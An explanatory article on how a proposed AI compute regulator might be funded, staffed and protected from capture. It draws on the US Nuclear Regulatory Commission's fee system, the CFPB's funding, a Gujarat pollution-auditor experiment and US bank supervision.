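# Funding, staffing and independence of AI compute regulators

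## What is an AI compute regulator, and what could compromise its independence?

An AI compute regulator is a public body that would keep an official record of the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence, check that the record is accurate, and enforce any legal duties that come with owning or using the chips. "Compute" means processing power. Developers of the most capable AI systems need a great deal of it, and they get it from AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Data centers hold thousands of these chips. Some developers own their data centers, and others rent computing power from cloud companies, which own large ones.

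Compute attracts would-be regulators because it is physical. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, but a chip has to be made in a factory, shipped to a building and supplied with electricity, and each step leaves traces. No country appears to have a dedicated compute regulator in late 2026, so the published designs are still proposals. They raise the old problem of whether a small agency can stay independent of the very rich companies it oversees. That depends largely on who pays for the agency, whether it can hire people who understand the hardware, and where those people worked before and hope to work next.

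### The registry and the daily work

Most of the designs begin with a compute registry, a record of who holds which AI chips, how many and where. In the plainest version, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners of AI chips and operators of data centers declare their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator, and each sale requires a new entry with the new owner and location. A second registry would cover data centers, including those that hold no AI chips today but could take them later. The paper's example threshold is power consumption above one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands, would exceed it. The paper rates both registries as highly feasible within a year.

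Other proposals are broader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and have large computing providers notify the US government of their large data centers and large cloud jobs. Reporting cloud jobs matters because a customer who owns no chips can still rent thousands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start earlier in the supply chain, by having chip manufacturers and their suppliers report how many chips they make, the chips' specifications, and who buys them.

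Declarations are only as reliable as the checks on them, so in that last design, inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. This work takes patience and is closer to auditing than to computer science. For example, if a factory's logs show 50,000 chips of one type and the registry accounts for 46,000, inspectors have to find the other 4,000.

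A compute regulator would also need to visit sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a far stricter regime than a domestic registry would need. It explains that big sites are hard to hide because satellites can see them, their waste heat shows up in thermal images, and one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Inspectors would follow up on such signs by going inside to check for chips. The draft even raises the possibility of visiting every aluminum smelter, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data center.

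Staff need more expertise to judge technical claims. A company may tell the regulator that a cluster of chips runs only harmless workloads, or that a security feature prevents tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would enforce or verify rules on the chip or server itself and that inspectors could retrofit to existing chips. It estimates that these are two to five years away. Before relying on such a device, a regulator would have to check that it works, and many of the people best able to do that will work for chip companies.

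Finally, a regulator might penalize companies by publishing their violations, imposing fines, or refusing export licenses to sellers with suspicious reporting patterns. Where the law requires permission to operate, it could suspend or revoke the permission of a licensee, a company that accepts inspection in return for that permission. This would be hard to do to a large cloud company, because hospitals, banks and government departments may run on its servers. If everyone expects the regulator never to do it, the threat gives the regulator little leverage.

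### Few companies, and scattered public bodies

A few companies own much of the computing power spread across these thousands of sites. Nvidia designs by far the largest share of the AI chips that other companies buy. Google and Amazon both design their own chips and rent them out through their clouds. Together with Microsoft, they run the three largest cloud businesses, while Meta builds very large data centers mainly for its own use. A compute regulator would therefore deal with the same few companies year after year. These companies would pay most of any fees it charged, supply most of the data it relied on, and employ most of the specialists it wanted to recruit.

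Several existing bodies do part of an AI compute regulator's job. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Department of Commerce, decides which advanced chips companies may export and to whom. The American and British AI safety institutes, both since renamed, test advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that neither had regulatory powers. The EU AI Office does have regulatory powers over the EU's AI market, under the AI Act. New York State has passed a law for an office to oversee developers of frontier AI, the most advanced class of models, but not chips. None of these bodies is responsible for keeping a general registry of who owns AI chips within its own borders.

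### What counts as capture

A regulator's loss of independence is usually called regulatory capture, an idea that George Stigler established in economics. His 1971 thesis, as quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), was that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Stigler's model, established firms want regulation because licenses and standards keep newcomers out. The benefits go to a few companies with strong reasons to organize, while the costs are spread thinly across a public with less reason to do so. Dickinson, a law professor, concludes from this and from regulators' ignorance of fast-moving technology that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law and the courts. His warning applies fully to a compute regulator, but his remedy fits less well, because a court that hears a case after harm has occurred cannot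 produce a current record of where the chips are.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review distinguishes two senses of regulatory capture. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad sense covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, but its drawback is that it includes nearly all lobbying. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more strictly, as regulation being consistently or repeatedly steered away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition, anyone alleging capture has to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

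Under that test, a regulator is not captured merely because it is funded by industry fees or hires Nvidia engineers, and a lenient decision may simply be the right one. The test covers weak rules as well as the anti-competitive ones that worried Stigler. The hardest part of applying it is defining the public interest, because people disagree about what that is for AI policy as a whole. This is easier for a compute regulator because its central duty is narrow. If it knows that chips are missing and, after pressure from the company concerned, does not look for them, it has clearly failed in that duty, whatever one's wider view of the public interest.

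### Money, knowledge and careers

Industry can influence a regulator through three channels, of which money is the most visible. Companies may pay the regulator's costs directly, in which case the regulator may fear losing their funding, or they may lobby the legislature that approves its budget.

A regulator that lacks technical knowledge can lose its independence without anyone offering or threatening anything. If it cannot assess a claim about a chip, it has to rely on someone who can, and that person usually works for the company making the claim. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that even the AI safety institutes, which test but do not regulate, might be less impartial because of their close and productive relationship with industry.

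The movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, usually called the "revolving door", can compromise the regulator's independence. Officials who came from industry may share its assumptions, and those who hope to work there later may avoid antagonizing potential employers.

In practice, these channels affect one another. A regulator short of money cannot match industry salaries, so it either hires fewer experts and relies more on company engineers, or recruits people who see the agency as a step in an industry career.

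The most useful direct study of AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry might influence policy and said which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

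Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many disliked the amount of industry influence. Most feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, Stigler's classic case of capture.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The experts disagreed about the movement of staff between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as rules took effect. One think-tank expert thought the revolving door might reach the scale seen in the defense sector, because a company's fortunes could depend on how an agency interprets a single line of law. Industry also pays for technical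 posts inside government. These posts bring in expertise, but the former staffer had seen that congressional offices with more technical expertise are less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be capture or better lawmaking, depending on the regulation.

The study is more informative about lawmaking than about agencies. There was hardly any AI regulation to enforce in early 2024, so the interviewees had little to say about enforcement, which would be most of a compute regulator's work. The counts also reflect what informed people thought important, not how much any channel changed policy.

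A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic and uses different evidence. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and searches for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It finds 249 cases. The most common involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious reading of existing laws. However, articles published around big political events will naturally contain a lot of lobbying and argument, and a company can break a copyright law without capturing the body that enforces it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the 249 would count as attempts at influence whose effect on the public interest has yet to be demonstrated. They still show that the industry has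 many routes to influence besides a regulator's budget and payroll.

### Independence from whom?

Regulators need independence from both the companies they regulate and the government, and protecting them from one can expose them to the other. An agency might be free of company influence and still drop a case because a minister wants the companies' investment. The most developed international standard on regulatory independence is in nuclear safety, and it addresses both dangers.

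The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law text) is a binding treaty adopted in Vienna in June 1994. Article 8 obliges each member state to set up a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and to ensure an effective separation between that body and any organization, state or private, concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The treaty does not define "adequate" or "effective", however, and the main check is that governments review one another's reports at meetings no more than three years apart.

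The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that writes nuclear safety standards, sets out general requirements for governments in GSR Part 1. These call on the state to give the regulator legal authority, competence and resources, and on the regulator to employ enough qualified staff for the number and nature of the facilities it oversees. They also call for the regulator to be free from political and economic pressure, whether from government departments or licensees. A companion IAEA safety guide acknowledges that no regulator can be absolutely independent of the rest of government, since it works within the state's laws and budget. The regulator needs freedom to decide safety questions, along with audits and public reporting to keep it accountable.

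The guide treats competence as a separate condition of independence. A regulator may hire outside experts if they are impartial, but it must keep enough skilled staff of its own to decide what advice it needs and judge the advice it gets. A compute regulator that borrowed all its chip engineers would fail this condition, even if the engineers were honest.

None of this binds anyone in AI. BIS and the American testing institute are both in the Department of Commerce, whose mission includes promoting American business. A compute regulator placed there would work alongside officials who promote the industry and might report to them, which is the arrangement Article 8 is meant to prevent.

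The guide says a regulator's funding should be adequate, stable and set out in law. Industry fees may form part of the budget, but the regulator should not depend on fines, because that would give it a financial interest in finding violations. No part of government that promotes the technology should decide or approve the regulator's spending. The guide leaves open how large a share companies should pay and who should control the total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from licensees but still needs Congress to approve its spending.

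## How does the US nuclear regulator charge its licensees, and does that free it from political control?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, the factories that make their fuel, and the hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. Congress appropriates the NRC's budget each year by passing a law that authorizes it to spend a stated sum. The NRC spends the money, bills its licensees for most of it, and hands the proceeds to the Treasury by the end of the fiscal year. The NRC's *General Questions about NRC Fees* says that all of the agency's funding comes from Congress and that licensees reimburse the government afterwards, although people often call such an agency "fee-funded".

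### From 33 percent to nearly everything

The oldest part of the system is the service fee, a charge for work done for one identifiable company. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets federal agencies charge such fees. Service fees cannot easily cover work that no single company requested, such as writing rules, so the NRC also charges annual fees, which spread its remaining costs over all licensees in a class.

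The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began charging annual fees in fiscal 1987. According to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), a 1985 budget law required the agency to recover 33 percent of its budget, and a 1987 law raised the share to at least 45 percent. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 then required it to recover about 100 percent, less some excluded amounts, for fiscal 1991 to 1995, and Congress later extended the requirement. Congress passed these laws as part of an effort to reduce the federal deficit, not to shield the regulator from politicians.

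Licensees complained that they were paying for work that did not benefit them, such as help for foreign regulators. Congress responded by lowering the share of the regulator's budget that fees had to cover by two percentage points a year from fiscal 2001, until it reached 90 percent in fiscal 2005.

Plant closures then added pressure, because they leave fewer companies to share the bill. *NRC Open to Dialogue on Fee Collection*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, quotes the NRC's then chairman, Kristine Svinicki, saying that the number of predicted shutdowns made fees a timely subject for Congress. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA) of 2019 restored the target of approximately 100 percent but applied it to a smaller sum, because the NRC first subtracts a list of excluded activities. It also capped the annual fee for power reactors.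 The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lengthened the list of exclusions and created a discount for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors.

### The fiscal 2026 calculation

Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The agency calculated its fees from that figure. Parts 170 and 171 of the federal regulations contain the two fee schedules.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
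| Budget set by Congress | 971.5 |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 |
| Amount to recover | 818.9 |
| Less expected service fees (Part 170) | −188.2 |
| Remainder for annual fees | 630.7 |
| Adjustment for invoices paid late | −0.1 |
| Annual fees (Part 171) | 630.6 |

The two kinds of fee total $818.8 million. In practice, then, "approximately 100 percent" recovery means that licensees pay about 84 percent of the budget and taxpayers pay the rest.

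The exclusions have several justifications. The largest group, at $76.4 million, is what the NRC calls fee-relief activities. Some of this money replaces fees that the NRC waives for nonprofit universities ($13.7 million) or reduces for small businesses ($10.4 million). Some pays for work with no obvious licensee to bill. For example, the NRC spends $24.9 million overseeing and supporting the "Agreement States", which regulate most users of radioactive material within their borders and collect their own fees.

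A further $17.0 million goes mostly on general homeland security work, which benefits the public as a whole. The last two groups amount to industrial policy. Congress excludes from fees $19.2 million for preparing rules and methods for advanced reactors, so that current operators do not pay for their future competitors. It also excludes $40.0 million under the ADVANCE Act. About half of that is for international work on nuclear exports and innovation, and about half covers overheads that advanced-reactor applicants no longer pay.

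NEIMA requires the NRC to collect service fees first, and annual fees cover the rest of the amount it must recover. If applicants request less work, or the staff finish it faster, annual fees go up unless the budget falls. This happened in 2026, when expected service fees fell from $205.4 million to $188.2 million and annual fees rose from $603.4 million to $630.6 million.

### From the class budget to one reactor's bill

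The NRC divides its licensees into classes and allocates part of its budget to each. Operating power reactors account for most of it, at $682.4 million in 2026. The agency subtracts the $158.6 million it expects reactor owners to pay in service fees, leaving $523.8 million. It then adds the class's share of two general costs, $0.9 million for the transport of radioactive material and $3.0 million for low-level waste, and makes a small billing adjustment. It divides the resulting $527.6 million equally among 95 reactors, which comes to $5.554 million each. Every operating reactor also pays $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel and decommissioning, bringing its annual fee to $5.879 million.

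The NRC charges the same annual fee for every reactor, regardless of its size or how well it is run. A troubled plant pays more overall only because additional inspections add to its service fees.

The NRC uses other methods where licensees differ too much for equal shares to make sense. It sets fuel factories' fees by scoring the regulatory effort that each type of process requires. The two factories licensed for highly enriched uranium each pay $5.827 million, while the three that make low-enriched fuel each pay $1.975 million. Roughly 2,200 users of radioactive material share $47.3 million in fees under a formula based on the complexity of their licenses and the cost and frequency of inspections. A company that X-rays welds typically pays $34,300. The NRC has also considered basing small companies' fees on how much radioactivity they hold or how often they use it, but it prefers a simple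 maximum fee.

The agency's annual fee for small modular reactors varies with the reactor's thermal power. None are operating yet, so nobody has paid it.

### What goes into $337 an hour

Service fees depend mainly on staff time. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Fees*, applicants pay for every hour that staff spend on their submissions. The standard rate for fiscal 2026 is $337 an hour.

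To get this rate, the NRC adds three costs, which total $788.9 million. Salaries and benefits for staff who work directly on its regulatory programs come to $361.3 million. Support within those programs costs $115.3 million. Agency-wide support, including computers, rent, personnel departments and the inspector general, costs another $312.3 million.

The NRC then divides that total, $788.9 million, by the hours available for direct work. It had budgeted for the equivalent of 1,582.1 full-time direct staff, each expected to spend 1,481 hours a year on direct work after leave, training and administration. That makes about 2.34 million hours and an hourly rate of $337. Only about $154 of the rate pays the people who do the direct work. About $49 goes to program support and $133 to the rest of the agency.

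Under this formula, the hourly rate can rise when staff leave, even if costs fall. Between 2025 and 2026, the costs included in the rate fell by 3.3 percent, but the rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because resignations left fewer direct staff to spread the overheads across. With the previous year's hours, the rate would have fallen to about $307.

Applicants for advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour. The ADVANCE Act allows the NRC to charge them only for the direct salaries and benefits of its reactor safety program. The NRC calculates the rate by dividing those costs, $282.8 million, by 1.83 million hours. The discount also covers work before a formal application until September 2030.

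A review that takes 10,000 hours, or nearly seven staff-years, would cost an ordinary applicant $3.37 million and an advanced-reactor applicant $1.54 million. Both would pay extra for outside contractors. During consultation on the 2026 fees, one commenter asked whether existing licensees would have to make up the $1.83 million difference through their annual fees. The NRC replied that the law specifies which costs to exclude. These include the overheads missing from the reduced rate, so taxpayers cover them.

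### When a reactor closes

The total is divided equally among operating reactors, so each reactor's fee depends on how many others remain open. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the class still needed to raise $527.6 million, the fee for each of the other 94 would rise by about $59,000, to $5.613 million. The closed reactor's licensee would stop paying the $5.554 million operating fee but would still pay the $325,000 fee for spent fuel and decommissioning.

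Each reactor closure raises the fee for the others by only about 1 percent, but the increases add up. If ten reactors closed, the remaining 85 would each owe $6.207 million, an increase of $653,000. The higher fees could make it slightly harder for the next struggling plant to stay open. These figures assume that the regulator's total costs stay the same. Some costs would fall, because closed reactors need fewer inspections, but computer systems, rule-writing and research cost about as much for 85 reactors as for 95.

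NEIMA limits this spiral by capping the annual fee for an operating reactor, as far as practicable, at its fiscal 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million. On the 2026 figures, the fee would exceed the cap once fifteen reactors had closed. The NRC would then need a smaller budget or more money from elsewhere.

When the closed Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the fee class for operating reactors, the number of reactors in the class rose from 94 to 95. The fee per reactor still rose by $235,000, because the class budget grew and expected income from service fees fell. With 95 reactors sharing the costs, adding or removing one changes the fee little. If only five companies shared a regulator's costs equally, the departure of one would raise the bills of the other four by a quarter.

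### Does hourly billing reward slow reviews?

Newer nuclear companies have complained about the fees for years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, argued that the first applicants in effect subsidize later ones, because they pay while the NRC develops procedures and trains staff for unfamiliar designs. In Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*, an executive at the reactor developer Kairos Power said his company had spent $2 million on NRC fees for a demonstration reactor that would earn no revenue, before the formal review had begun.

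The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the NRC had done since 2017 to improve its fee-setting and billing. It reported that industry representatives still had difficulties with both. GAO interviewed only a small sample of licensees, so the interviews cannot show how common the difficulties were.

The NRC's fees go to the Treasury, so extra hours bring the agency no extra money. This answers a more serious accusation, that the NRC has a reason to take longer, like a lawyer who bills by the hour. The accusation would be hard to answer if the agency kept its fees.

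If NRC staff spend 1,000 unnecessary hours on an application, the applicant's bill rises by $337,000, but the agency's budget does not change. Annual fees only have to raise what service fees do not, so once the agency updates its estimates, the annual bills of the 95 operating reactors fall by $337,000 in total, or about $3,500 each.

The 2026 accounts support this reply, since the NRC worked faster without losing funding. It finished reviews of license renewals in fewer hours than before, which helped to reduce expected service fees by $17.2 million, but its budget rose by $27.4 million. This is a single year, and service fees also fell because the NRC completed a large design review and the federal government shut down for part of the year.

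That rules out a direct incentive to work slowly, but a weaker one may remain because managers can cite a heavy workload when they ask Congress for next year's budget. Before the recent reforms, the fee system also gave the agency little reason to hurry, since the applicant was billed for the extra hours and bore the delay. Slow reviews may owe more to caution, since a regulator gets most of the blame for an accident but little of the credit when a reactor opens six months early. Changing how the agency bills would not remove this reason for caution.

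### The 2026 caps

Since October 1, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has capped its service fees for most formal reviews. In *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026), the agency presents the cap as a way for companies to know their maximum costs in advance. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, gave broader reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026), saying that the NRC needed to encourage accountability among its staff and lower barriers to new technology.

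The fees for each type of review have a maximum. For a combined license to build and operate a reactor, with no earlier approvals to rely on, the maximum is $30.1 million at the standard rate and $14.6 million for an advanced reactor. Renewing a reactor license may cost up to $5.4 million. Once the NRC accepts a complete application, it must set a lower cap for that application if the case looks simpler than the maximum allows for. Fees for work before that point have no cap, so the caps would not have reduced the first $2 million Kairos was charged.

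The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", which means that the applicant did or failed to do something that a diligent company could have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or significantly more work. A government shutdown does not count.

If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promises not to charge the difference to the applicant or other licensees, through either service fees or annual fees. It doesn't say outright who will pay, but it must be taxpayers, because the agency has already spent Treasury money that nobody will repay. For example, if a license renewal with a cap of $5.418 million takes 18,000 staff hours at $337 an hour, the work costs $6.066 million and the Treasury loses $648,000.

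Some commenters argued that this breaks the law, because NEIMA requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs. The NRC responds that NEIMA requires recovery only "to the maximum extent practicable" and lets the commission identify activities for fee relief. It says these provisions leave room for occasional overruns, though it does not expect any.

The NRC based its fee caps on the cost of past reviews, adjusted for inflation and with outliers removed, but it also allowed for savings that it expects from recent reforms and has not yet achieved. According to the agency's answers to the public, two earlier reactor designs cost their applicants between $45 million and $70 million to certify. The cap for certifying a new design is now $33.6 million. The comparison is imperfect because the older figures include consultation before the application and later revisions, but the NRC is still assuming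 that reviews will be considerably quicker.

Commenters also feared that staff would avoid questions that might push a review over its cap, and that applicants would answer slowly once they no longer paid for extra hours. The NRC replied that the caps would encourage staff to identify important safety issues early. Both effects are plausible, and after a week nobody can know which will be stronger. But the caps put pressure on reviewers that hourly billing did not. A reviewer who wants another 2,000 hours to examine a safety problem now has to explain to managers why the agency should exceed a published limit.

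### What Congress controls

Licensees repay more than four-fifths of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget through fees, but this does not free it from political control, because Congress still decides how much the agency may spend and can attach conditions. In 2026 several commenters asked the NRC to use money left over from earlier years to reduce annual fees. The agency answered that it could do so only if Congress directed it to and lowered the current year's budget accordingly. Congress's only instruction about leftover money had been to spend $12.4 million of it on a university program.

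The shutdown shows more clearly that charging fees does not free the NRC from political control. When Congress failed to pass a budget in time, licensees still held licenses and owed fees, but the NRC billed less because the shutdown disrupted its work. An agency funded directly by its fees could have kept working.

Fee recovery may still offer some protection from budget cuts. Cutting $50 million of recoverable spending from the NRC's budget barely reduces the deficit, because the agency will then collect about $50 million less from licensees. Congress saves more by cutting an agency that relies on taxes. But fees also give licensees a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. Several commenters on the 2026 rule objected to the overall size of the NRC's budget.

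### What the president controls

The White House has a say in both the NRC's budget request and its fees. The NRC cannot publish the request until the president's budget office permits it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the NRC submitted its 2026 fee rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the budget office that reviews major regulations. Presidents had exempted independent commissions from such reviews for decades, until Donald Trump ended that practice by executive order in February 2025.

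In May 2025 he went much further with Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". He told the agency to completely revise its regulations and guidance and to set binding deadlines of at most 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor and 12 months for one on keeping an existing reactor running. The same order called for the fee caps as a way to enforce the deadlines. The NRC has left the deadlines to a later rule, but it has already said it would charge no service fees for work done after a deadline unless the applicant was at fault.

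The caps are therefore evidence that fees do not protect a regulator from politicians. A president used the fee schedule to change how quickly the agency works, without needing to change its appropriation.

Political direction can be legitimate. Voters elect presidents partly to decide how fast the country should build reactors, and long, expensive reviews also have drawbacks for the public. The order does not tell the NRC to approve any particular application, and the agency says it will finish its safety reviews even when they exceed a cap. A president can shorten procedures and still leave safety decisions to the regulator, as the IAEA's standards require. No one will know whether the NRC can meet the new limits without examining designs less thoroughly until it has completed some reviews under them.

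The NRC's purpose has also moved closer to the industry's. Its standard description of itself, printed on the announcement of the fee rule, now includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". That wording is awkward given the Convention on Nuclear Safety's rule against mixing regulation with promotion, especially in an announcement about lowering barriers for nuclear projects. It could, however, just mean that licensing a safe plant enables its deployment.

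The president's most direct power over the NRC is over its personnel, and funding the agency through licensees' fees did not stop Trump from using that power. On June 13, 2025, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Joe Biden. The law that established the agency allows a president to remove commissioners for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had given no such cause, and the White House replied that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority.

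On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court explicitly overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions. The opinion left one exception, quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". That exception is unlikely to cover the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses, inspects and fines companies.

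### Money from outside the annual budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of banks and other lenders, has a funding arrangement that looks much safer. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, it kept the bureau's funding out of the annual budget process. The director instead asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for the amount he or she considers reasonably necessary, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it from its earnings, up to a legal limit. The companies the bureau supervises do not fund it.

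Payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding in court, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to control public spending more closely. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for designated purposes. Congress may therefore give a regulator funding that continues from year to year without a new vote.

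The bureau's independence did not last, because its funding depends on a request from its director. During Trump's first term, the Supreme Court decided that a president could dismiss the bureau's head, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting head of the bureau as well. Vought promptly told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress used an ordinary budget law to nearly halve the maximum that the bureau could request.

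In November 2025 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Federal Reserve's "earnings" meant its profits, and that the bureau could draw only on those. Because the Fed had been running losses, they reasoned, it had nothing to transfer and the bureau could not lawfully ask for money. A federal judge rejected that interpretation at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested money again while the litigation over the bureau's future continued.

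The CFPB's funding was designed to withstand a hostile Congress, and the constitutional challenge to it failed, but the design did not protect the agency from a director who did not want the money. A law could fix this for a compute regulator by setting the amount by formula and making the transfer automatic, so that no one has to request it. A later Congress could still change the formula, and a president with the power to dismiss the regulator's leaders could replace them with people who left the money unspent.

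## Are regulators more lenient towards the companies that pay them?

The NRC's fees go to the Treasury, so a reactor owner who resents an inspection cannot punish the agency by withholding payment. Other regulators have less protection, and so do the private inspectors that some of them rely on. It is hard to measure whether payment makes them lenient, because the companies that pay most are usually the largest, and these also employ more people, hire better lawyers and are harder to inspect. A study of factory pollution in western India comes closest to separating the effect of payment from these other differences.

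### Who hires the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The state's High Court, which set up the system, tried to keep the auditors honest. A firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams must renew their certificates every two years, and it can lose its certification for false reports.

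These rules did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The four economists and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked by lottery. A central pool paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees and the most accurate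 half earned 52,500.

The engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors. There, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a dirty plant that suddenly looks very clean attracts attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths.

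The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them. Random assignment of auditors, pooled pay and repeat measurements began together. The accuracy bonus started later, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it improved reporting further, but not from the randomized comparison.

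Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the same year and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Higher pay alone is also a doubtful explanation, because doing an audit properly cost a firm an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more.

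Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. If the plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks the measurements. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test the parts separately.

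The results also have limited scope. The plants were small or medium-sized, the new rules lasted two years, and around 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. The auditors were private firms with no power to punish anyone. The study shows that inspectors who depend on a company for repeat business will misreport to please it, and that a change in the rules can largely stop them. A government regulator that charges a fee set by law differs from these auditors because the company cannot hire someone else.

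### Banks that could choose their supervisor

But American banks have long been able to do something close to that. A bank needs a charter, or license to operate, and the type of charter determines its supervisor. Nationally chartered banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. State-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits. Thrifts, which are savings banks that specialize in home loans, had their own supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), until Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis.

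The OCC, the OTS and the state departments all charged fees to the banks they supervised, so a bank that changed its charter took its fees to the new supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that small banks tend to prefer state charters, partly because the fees are lower, and that state departments often advertise their "accessibility". JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back.

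Defenders of this system argue that competition protects banks from overbearing supervisors and removes unnecessary rules. Critics fear that supervisors will compete by being lax. Simply comparing the banks under each supervisor cannot settle the argument, because a supervisor whose banks fail more often may be too soft, or risky banks may have chosen it.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule that leaves no choice of examiner. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines who inspects next, regardless of the bank's condition. Both examiners use the same rating system, CAMELS, named after the initials of its six components, which include capital and management. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it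 may merge or open branches. The study compared the ratings each bank received from the two types of examiner between 1996 and 2010.

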